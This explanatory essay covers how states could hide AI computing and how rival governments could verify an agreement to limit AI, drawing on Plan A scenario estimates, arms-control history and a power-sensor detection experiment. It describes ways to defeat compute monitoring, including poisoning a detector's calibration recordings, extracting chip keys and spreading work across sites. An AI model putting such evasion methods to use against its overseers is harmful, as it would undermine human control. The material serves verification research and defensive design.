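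Seawater would solve the cooling problem. Teague and colleagues calculate that the heat from a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 35 metres down in a normal coastal current, would change the surface temperature by less than its natural variation. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and nobody can yet make repairs inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

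An underwater site would also be conspicuous during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the large power cables such a site needs. The capsule that Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 used 240 kilowatts, so a 150-megawatt cluster would need more than 600 times as much power. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to build underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

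Industrial buildings are the easiest of the three to use, because deliveries of equipment and the movement of staff look normal there, but it is hard to find one that is large enough. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s at one site would draw 32 megawatts, and that only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide that. Most are refineries, steel mills, chemical plants and similar sites, whose output and energy use are well documented. A smaller project could be hidden at many more sites.

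### Using civilian data centres

A state that only needs to hide the purpose of its computing can use data centres that everyone knows about. Bayin Ulanqab alone has computing power equivalent to more than 100,000 H100 chips. The state would not need to build anything or explain an unusual power supply, and satellites would show the same cooling fans running. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, so outsiders could not tell from total power use whether military work had replaced some of the commercial work.

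The state could also divide the work among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank deposit into small sums to avoid a reporting rule. Dividing the work would keep each company's share too small to attract attention, but would add the communication problems of distributed training.

The main drawbacks of using a company's chips for military work are lost business and weaker secrecy. Every chip the military takes is unavailable to paying customers, who may notice delays or higher prices. The operator's engineers can see which jobs are running, and foreign intelligence services may already have access to the company's networks. A government with enough control over its companies could reduce these risks by reserving whole buildings for vetted staff, though closing a building to its usual workers might attract attention.

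Parshall cites research showing that training a model and ordinary use of it produce different patterns of power use at a data centre's meter. But a foreign government would need access to the meter to detect this difference, and military and commercial training could look exactly alike. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which are more likely to reveal what a known data centre is used for.

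## How much AI computing could be hidden, and what it could do

The most detailed public estimate of how much AI computing a state could hide is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. They estimate that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing out of an agreement with the United States. Their median estimate is the equivalent of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than the world's largest data centre holds today. They also argue that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. This argument is fairly strong for a project a third of the median size, but weaker for one of the median size.

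*AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They move their chips to data centres that the other side can inspect, publish all their AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan works only if neither side can secretly keep enough chips to build superintelligence first.

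### How the estimate works

The AI Futures Project imagines a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning one year before the deal, and an equally well-run American effort to find them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the search in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Governments would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. Inspectors at the chip factories would send all new chips to monitored sites. China's hidden stock would therefore be mostly chips diverted before the deal, and China could not easily add to it.

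The 0.1% to 1.4% range is an 80% interval for how much China could divert without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. Avoiding that kind of evidence is easier than avoiding suspicion. Doubts about the purpose of Syria's reactor kept the United States from bombing it in 2007, and similar doubts could protect a hidden AI project. The range leaves out the chance that the United States finds the project later, which the group models separately.

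Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain. The range covers only Chinese cheating, though China would have just as much reason to worry about hidden American chips.

### Why the published figures differ

The group's published figures measure different things. Alexander reports that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. In the scenario, one Chinese project built under a hydroelectric dam has about 500,000 H100e, and the world total is about 200 million at the start of 2029.

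| Published figure | What it describes | Out of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | Existing chips that governments could locate | 3 million not located |
| About 99% | Computing in large, declarable data centres | 2 million elsewhere |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | What China could divert (80% interval) | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 1.5 million H100e | Median diversion, before any later detection | 0.75% |
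| 500,000 H100e | The hidden project in one storyline | 0.25% |

The 1.5% of chips that Alexander leaves untracked is just above the top of the group's range, so it is best read as a cautious upper limit. He also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, which would greatly change the result. If China had a tenth of the world's AI computing, 1.5% of its chips would be only 300,000 H100e. To divert 1.5 million, China would have to hide about one in 13 of its chips.

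China could plausibly acquire that many. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into the country by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, more than the storyline's whole project uses. Powering them in secret would be harder. At the efficiency projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 1.5 million H100e would need about 790 megawatts including cooling, and the storyline's 500,000 would need about 260 megawatts. With chips no better than those at Huawei's Horinger site, the figures would be about 4,400 and 1,500 megawatts. A large dam could supply the lower amounts, and river water could cool the chips, but builders would have to excavate the halls without attracting attention.

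The state could instead spread the chips over sites of just under 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. With the more efficient chips, it would need about 26 sites for 500,000 H100e and 79 for 1.5 million. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of outsiders finding at least one in the first year would be 74% with 26 sites and 98% with 79. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that wants AI development halted, concludes that a scattered operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Like Parshall's method, that conclusion is more convincing for a private group than for a government.

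### What the hidden chips could do

Even the storyline's smaller project could do a lot of military work. At the efficiency Parshall assumes, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a month. It could also run existing models, with enough chips for nearly 900 simultaneous efforts the size of the attack on HAWK.

A state could therefore use a hidden project to look for software flaws, design weapons or train control software for drones, even if it were far from building superintelligence. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with a more ambitious aim, which is to gain a lead so large that other states could no longer resist.

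### Why a decisive lead could take more than a decade

Alexander reports that the group calculated such a lead would take "somewhere north of a decade". One reader of the scenario worked out that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044 and was baffled, because the agreement stops the race only about a year before the finish. An author replied in AI Futures Project's discussion thread that progress depends heavily on computing. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research and development, while the hidden project would have only 500,000.

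Larsen's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing would take six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. In the model behind this figure, capability grows at a rate T × S, where T is the rate of training computation and S is the efficiency of the software. Researchers improve the software, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If research effort is proportional to computing raised to the power α, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, then cutting computing by a factor of k eventually slows progress by a factor of

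N = k^((α + β) / (1 + β))

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, a tenfold cut in chips slows progress by a factor of 5.6. The slowdown is less than tenfold because researchers can partly make up for missing chips with better software. If new ideas quickly become much harder to find, they can't do this, and the slowdown approaches tenfold.

The same formula works for larger cuts, though less reliably. The table assumes that the leading open project uses 20 million H100e for research, a fifth of the world's research total. It also assumes that the hidden rival starts at a point from which the leader would take one year to reach superintelligence.

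| Hidden project (H100e) | Computing compared with the leader | Time to superintelligence (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1/100 | 36 years (12 to 64) |
| 500,000 | 1/40 | 18 years (7 to 28) |
| 1.5 million | 1/13 | 7.5 years (4 to 10) |
| 2.8 million | 1/7 | 4.6 years (3 to 6) |

On these assumptions, the claim of more than a decade holds for the storyline's project but not for one of the median size. The hidden project could go faster by copying published research, or slower as its chips wore out. One commenter thought most chips break after about five years of use. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year, only 35% would be left after ten years.

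Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) separately support the view that computing limits progress. They derived that the "time horizon" of AI agents, a measure of how long a task an agent can complete, grows in proportion to computing. But their model rules out AI rapidly improving its own software without more chips, the scenario in which a small hidden project would be most dangerous.

### Better algorithms and stolen models

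A good enough algorithm could let a small cluster do the work of a much larger one. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find ways to get about 1.2 times as much from the same chips, sometimes about 2 times and very occasionally about 10 times. One tenfold gain would let 500,000 H100e do training work that would take 5 million with older methods. Alexander accepts that once a dangerous model can be trained on an ordinary university's hardware, an agreement that does not rely on trust becomes impossible.

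Plan A adds to this risk by requiring companies to publish their research, which a hidden project could also read. It argues that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects anyway, so most permitted progress should come from adding chips. It also expects companies to spend less on new algorithms if competitors can copy them at once, though co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the reduction would have to come from regulation.

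Regulators would try to steer companies towards improvements that are difficult to copy or that work only on a very large scale. Epoch AI's article tests whether important advances depend on scale. It adds known advances to a small language model and measures how much computing each one saves. Such tests can't show whether someone will discover a new, much more efficient method.

Some critics would rather restrict research or dismantle the chip industry. Kokotajlo's group answered that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might bring a large one in a world that had given up advanced AI. The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry replied that a hidden AI in that world would have no robot factories to take over, and that other states would notice if it started building them. Both points seem right, so with fewer legal chips,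 a hidden cluster would be relatively more powerful, but its use in the outside world would be easier to see.

Stealing a finished model would save a hidden project years of work. Under Plan A, companies would keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Guards would also search staff for memory sticks. But Larsen lists as an open question whether governments could tell early on that these measures work. In the scenario, governments are confident enough to resume development in January 2030. If they were not, the group would keep the pause in place.

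A rival could also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Larsen wants better ways to limit how much a rival could gain from this. Neither theft nor distillation would give the hidden project more chips, but both would leave it with less progress to make. If it had only three months of the leader's progress left to make, the times in the table would fall to about four and a half years with 500,000 H100e and under two years with 1.5 million.

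### Late agreements and weak enforcement

A later agreement would leave a similarly short distance for a hidden project to cover. The AI Futures Project warns that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts when AI is already speeding up its own development. The world would also have more chips by then, so diverting the same percentage would give a hidden project more computing.

Plan A allows AI to reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, which could also give a surviving hidden project a better starting point. The group expects detection to have improved by then, and expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Much of that confidence depends on reliable lie detectors and better ways to monitor data centres. One author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in a world like the scenario's. The group thinks a project of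 this size would very likely be found even without them, but is less sure.

The estimate's weakest assumption is about enforcement, because present controls fall far short of what it requires. Public analysts can trace about 78% of the world's AI chips to an owner, but governments would have to locate 98.5%. Their customer records and inspectors would help narrow that gap. But IFP, a Washington think tank, is still recommending that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing and that officials fix gaps in chip controls. China could also start diverting chips more than a year before a deal, and it could draw on the many poorly documented chips that smugglers have already brought in.

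Even good evidence might not lead to action. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous, whereas a radar operator can see a missile launch. It adds that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of threatening to destroy each other's data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that governments would still be better off handling each case as it came than in an open race. That may be true, but a hidden project could still gain time while governments argued, as Germany did in the 1920s.

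### What it means to find nothing

If inspectors and spies find no hidden project, other states should be somewhat more confident that none exists. How much more depends on how likely the search was to find a real one. If p is the probability of a project before the search and d is the chance that the search would have found it, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that China has a hidden project. If they had an 80% chance of detecting a project if one existed, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If their chance of detecting it was 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%.

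| Chance of finding a real project | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% |

Nobody knows the right value for d. One commenter on *AI 2040* put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but gave no calculation. The 11 nuclear programmes took a median of six years to come to light. If AI projects had the same median and a constant yearly risk of exposure, about 69% would come to light within ten years, which is similar to the commenter's figure. But the nuclear record leaves out programmes that nobody found.

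On the same assumption, only 11% of hidden projects would be discovered in the first year. A year without a discovery would therefore lower a 10% probability of a hidden project only to 9%. Finding nothing would reassure governments least at the start of an agreement, when they would be deciding whether to trust it.

Analysts are also likely to find something suspicious but inconclusive, such as an unexplained power line to a dam. Suppose they would see such a sign in 80% of cases where a secret project existed and 10% of cases where it did not. Seeing one would raise the probability of a secret project from 10% to 47%. That would justify an urgent request to inspect the site, but it would be a poor basis for bombing it.

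### Staff as a signature

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. If each person who knows the purpose has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, a team of 300 has a 95% chance of a leak within ten years, and a team of 30 has a 26% chance. Another commenter on the scenario argued that hidden stocks of chips would tend to shrink over time as new leaders took over, employees changed their minds and intelligence agencies kept looking.

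Researchers disappearing from public work could be a better clue under Plan A than they are today, when AI companies keep much of their research secret. If every company had to publish, a group of specialists who suddenly stopped would stand out, just as Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing. The state could avoid this by recruiting new graduates who had never published, or by having its experts keep up their public work while working part-time on the secret project. Analysts could also look for people who had left their jobs, moved to a remote town or stopped attending conferences.

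The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection as one way to check what AI developers say. Such protection could work well at a company in a country with independent courts, but it would do little for an engineer in a state's own secret project, who could face much the same risks as the scientists at Biopreparat.

AI that can do research would reduce the number of people who need to know a hidden project's purpose. A state might replace several hundred researchers with a few dozen people who set goals and check results, and choose them for loyalty as much as for skill. If ten people knew, at the same yearly risk per person, the chance of a leak over a decade would be under 10%. The project would also be most dangerous at this stage, because the AI systems replacing its researchers could speed up its progress.

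The chips would still need people to look after them. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need one technician's visit a year. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would need about 31,000 visits a year, enough work for about 125 technicians making one visit each working day. Using newer chips that each do the work of several H100s would reduce the number of visits. The state would also need builders, electricians and lorry drivers to set up the sites. Few of these workers would know what the chips were computing, but any of them could tell a foreign government where they had worked.

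## Checking an agreement to limit AI

In the first half of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would require. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in February Washington cut its demand to seven a year on Soviet territory, while Moscow said it might accept two or three. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Inspections would also be hard to agree on for AI, because inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing can usually learn other things there. Researchers think governments could learn to check declared data centres within several years. Finding hidden sites would still depend heavily on intelligence work, and AI in weapons would be much harder to check.

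### The inspection dispute of 1963

Other countries can collect debris from a nuclear test in the open air, as the Americans did in 1949. An underground test mostly produces a tremor, which seismologists in 1963 could not always tell from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors.

They had earlier asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). By February 1963 William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, expected only 40 or 50 such tremors a year. He thought intelligence could explain perhaps half of them, as the CIA's director noted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*.

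That would leave about 25 tremors a year. If one of them was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 12% chance of reaching it, and seven would give them 28%. If five of the 25 were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 50% with three visits and 84% with seven. Foster's staff likewise thought the Soviets could probably get away with one or a few small tests, but not with a useful series.

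But seven was not a technical minimum. Foster privately thought six would be acceptable, and Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider five. A misunderstanding made compromise harder. After two informal conversations in late 1962, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean had spoken without an interpreter and insisted he had said eight to ten.

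On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to allow even one visit by inspectors, because he thought it would help the Americans to spy. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. Burr and Montford quote his later explanation that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Ten days after his refusal, negotiators finished a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground testing continued for three more decades.

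### Why states refuse inspections

Khrushchev's worry is an example of what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the same access may show an enemy where it is weak or how to attack it. If the access that would satisfy one side is unsafe for the other, they can't make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

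Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state that allows no inspections will keep its promise not to arm if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and k is the cost of the secret work. G is how much better off the cheating side would be with the weapon than if it were caught.

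Suppose λ is 10%, S is 1 and k is 0.1. The other side then needs a 33% chance of detecting each round of work if G is 5, and an 89% chance if G is 10. An agreement to limit a weapon that might prove decisive, such as superintelligence, therefore needs much better detection. If spies and satellites can't detect work that reliably, the state must let inspectors in. But if the inspectors learn too much, their own government may do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

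Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It had some reason to believe this, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated UNSCOM's monitoring.

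Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, negotiators settled on narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Many proposals for checking data centres try to do something similar.

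### Where AI fits among other technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to see why states had managed to limit some and not others. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected state, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

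| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: many ways to check | Warships and aircraft: intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspectors can examine a power station closely without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why so many states accept them. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into a "dead zone" of technologies whose purpose is hard to check without exposing other secrets. An inspector would need to see the inner workings of an AI system to know what it was for, and those could reveal other military or commercial secrets. They suggest that governments agree on how they use AI instead of on what they may own, though other states could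 then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

This is persuasive for the software in a drone or a command post, but less so for training large models, which takes big, visible data centres. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) ranks such computing as harder to verify than missiles in fixed silos but easier than biotechnology. Chips have as many innocent uses as the fermenters that make the Biological Weapons Convention so hard to verify, but they are much easier to count than bacteria.

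### Looking for undeclared chips

Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking an AI agreement in two. Governments have to find out whether anyone is using large numbers of undeclared chips, and whether the declared chips are being used as their owners say.

A chip register would help inspectors detect undeclared chips. Owners would report the serial number and location of every advanced chip, and inspectors would check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Auditors could test whether the register was complete by comparing it with the production and sales records of the few manufacturers. The register would be least reliable for chips that changed hands before it began. The AI Futures Project estimates that China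 could hide up to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, mostly in such chips.

Some location checks could be done remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip answers using a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question is sent must come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore was not in Beijing, but not which building it was in. The owner could defeat the check by extracting the key, and a chip that never answers could be either broken or hidden.

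Inspectors would also need to visit unlisted sites. Under a challenge inspection, one state names a suspicious site and the other must let inspectors in at short notice, much as the Additional Protocol allows at nuclear sites. Daley proposes "managed access", in which both sides agree what inspectors may see. Governments would probably argue about the number of visits, as they did in 1963. Seven visits a year would achieve little if inspectors chose sites at random from the hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts, so they would need good leads.

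Staff could supply some of those leads. Inspectors could interview engineers and technicians separately and look for contradictions, and governments could set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count both among the methods that need the least new technology, but call their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them.

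### Checking what declared chips do

Engineers have proposed three ways to find out what the chips in a declared data centre are computing.

Each chip could log traces of its work, and trusted computers could analyse the logs without showing the operator's data to the inspectors. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, because companies want protection from hackers. But a government would have to trust that the manufacturer had not left a secret way in, and its rival might control that manufacturer. Operators might also have to replace older chips.

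Inspectors could instead put recording devices on the cables between chips and compare the traffic with what the operator declared. Technicians could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

The third method combines sensors with repeated calculations. The operator gives its code, data and results to a small group of computers that both sides have examined. These computers repeat random portions of the work and check that the answers match. Sensors on the power supply help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Suppose the sensors imply 100 units of computing and the declared work accounts for 97. The three-unit gap could come from measurement error or a secret project, and at a site with 100,000 chips it would represent the work of 3,000.

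Repeating the work exactly is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same problem, depending on the order in which they add numbers. Checkers therefore have to allow some difference, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues also want tests to detect code and data designed to fool checkers who repeat only part of the work.

### What researchers think is feasible, and when

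Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal a violation without the others. The three technical layers are records kept by the chips, devices on the cables, and sensors with repeated calculations. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. But many of the technologies did not exist when they wrote in 2025, and they expect that states could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They do not give a date for that progress in their summary.

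*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses whether governments could verify several kinds of agreement immediately or after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
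| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The plan for data centres has two main parts. Engineers would install simple devices, built only for verification, next to the chips. Both sides would also inspect and guard a special data centre, which would analyse the secret records and release only the conclusions.

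Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use the same chips for secret work. They were more optimistic about how much effort governments would make. If governments started at the end of 2026, five years of work would end in late 2031, about two years after the agreement imagined in Plan A.

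Weapons are much harder to check than data centres. A data centre stays in one place, and its owner can put the chips in a sealed enclosure with sensors around it. A drone carries its computer into the field, where no inspector can watch it or notice a change of software. Few armies would let a rival examine that software, because it might reveal how the drone chooses targets or resists jamming. Harack and colleagues therefore expect detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices to stay politically difficult even with the best available verification methods.

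Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only large-scale computing. That could include training a large military model, but not the small computer that steers a drone. A state could therefore comply with a well-checked limit on training and still put AI into as many weapons as it liked.

### An experiment with a chip's power supply

In November 2026, Kimpson tested one of the technical checks (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). A coil clamped round the auxiliary power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip measured the current almost 200,000 times a second, and Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings over several days.

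The imaginary operator had declared that the chip would only answer users' requests or sit idle, and training was forbidden. Kimpson tried to disguise training in five ways, including alternating it with permitted work, running both at once, changing the timing of the training steps and lowering the chip's power limit.

Earlier researchers had mostly taught software to recognise training from examples. In two studies, this software was 97% or 98% accurate on ordinary training, but in one of them detection fell to 43% for a disguise the software had not seen before. Kimpson's software learned only what the permitted work looked like. It scored how unusual each five-second stretch of recording was and flagged any score above a threshold, which Kimpson had set using separate recordings of permitted work.

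The software flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained disguised training. In a longer test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among permitted work. The software raised an alarm only when three of five successive stretches looked unusual. It caught all 188, typically three seconds after training began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. More than eight of those hours were idle, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip remains very uncertain.

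The method fails if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of both the recordings used to train the software and those used to set the alarm threshold, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the idle time. An inspector would notice that at once. When Kimpson left it out of only the training recordings, the threshold rose, and the software missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

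An operator could cause such a failure on purpose. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold hid the training that was hardest to detect. The software still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test using only that kind would not have revealed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings and then test the system with well-disguised training.

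The alarm also shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. It was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent running ordinary calculations unrelated to AI. An operator with many customers would have to declare and record every kind of work it did, or inspectors would spend their time investigating harmless work.

This experiment was far simpler than monitoring a frontier data centre. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and did not let the operator adjust its disguises after studying the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Analysts could ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but nobody has yet shown that this works on a large site. The experiment is good evidence that a sensor outside the chip can detect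 training without examples of every disguise, provided that inspectors control how the system learns what is normal.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, argues that better sensors could make an agreement less likely. A government that hands over data for an AI agreement has to consider everything a rival might learn from it, including with better AI in the future. Regular reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are, or how quickly the country could move computing to military work.

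Kimpson's coil, for example, could distinguish a chip reading users' requests from one writing answers, so a rival would learn something about the operator's business as well as its compliance.

In Daley's account, the inspected government responds by providing less data. The other side is then less sure that it is complying and asks for more access, which makes the inspected government more worried about spying. Politicians who dislike the agreement can make this worse by treating any possible way of cheating as proof that the agreement is worthless. For example, opponents of a full nuclear test ban pointed to a real technique for hiding tests, which was to muffle the tremor by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. They assumed that the Soviets could do this easily, while supporters pointed out the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Scientific evidence alone could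 not settle how much risk to accept.

Proposals by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues already address part of this. They would let inspectors learn whether an operator had complied without seeing its models, data or code. Software would analyse the sensitive records inside a guarded facility and release only a short result. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case for a draft proposal by a researcher named Cankaya. It argues that rivals who do not trust each other at all could still check what happens in a data centre, if the designers assume that distrust from the start.

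Kimpson's equipment produced about 3.2 million bits of data a second, while a yes-or-no answer contains one bit. A daily answer would give a rival 365 bits a year, which is probably less than it would learn about a laboratory from job advertisements.

Daley accepts that such methods can limit what an official report reveals, and wants the inspected government to be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. But a rival can combine even a short answer with satellite images, purchase records and what its spies learn. A "no" would also lead to an inspection, which would reveal much more. Privacy-preserving checks therefore seem to protect secrets well in routine reports, but less well when something looks wrong. Nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile state.

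Daley's argument also depends on what governments want. They might accept limited monitoring if each mainly wanted a warning of what the others were doing, but a government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give its rivals that warning. An inspection system would also have to discover a forbidden training run before the operator had finished and copied the model.

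### Where American and Chinese diplomacy stands

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited the White House in September 2026 to discuss AI among other subjects. That month the United States proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents, which could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Alerts don't verify what a state is doing, though, because the government responsible for an incident decides whether to report it, and a state with a secret project would not report one.

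Presidents Trump and Xi followed this with a joint statement in November. A joint statement can commit leaders to further talks, but neither side can check the other's data centres without inspections or technical monitoring.

An agreement without inspections would have precedents. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and warns that such agreements have nothing to slow their collapse when trust declines. The 1963 test ban had no inspectors either, but each side could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance. Governments have no comparable way to detect a banned training run in a data centre full of permitted work.

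Technical preparation could begin before an agreement is politically possible. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends starting it even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts on verification. The international Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process and suggests short rounds of testing, which companies, chip makers and independent scientists could start unofficially. The tests would measure what each method can detect, how much sensitive information it reveals and how quickly it provides a warning.
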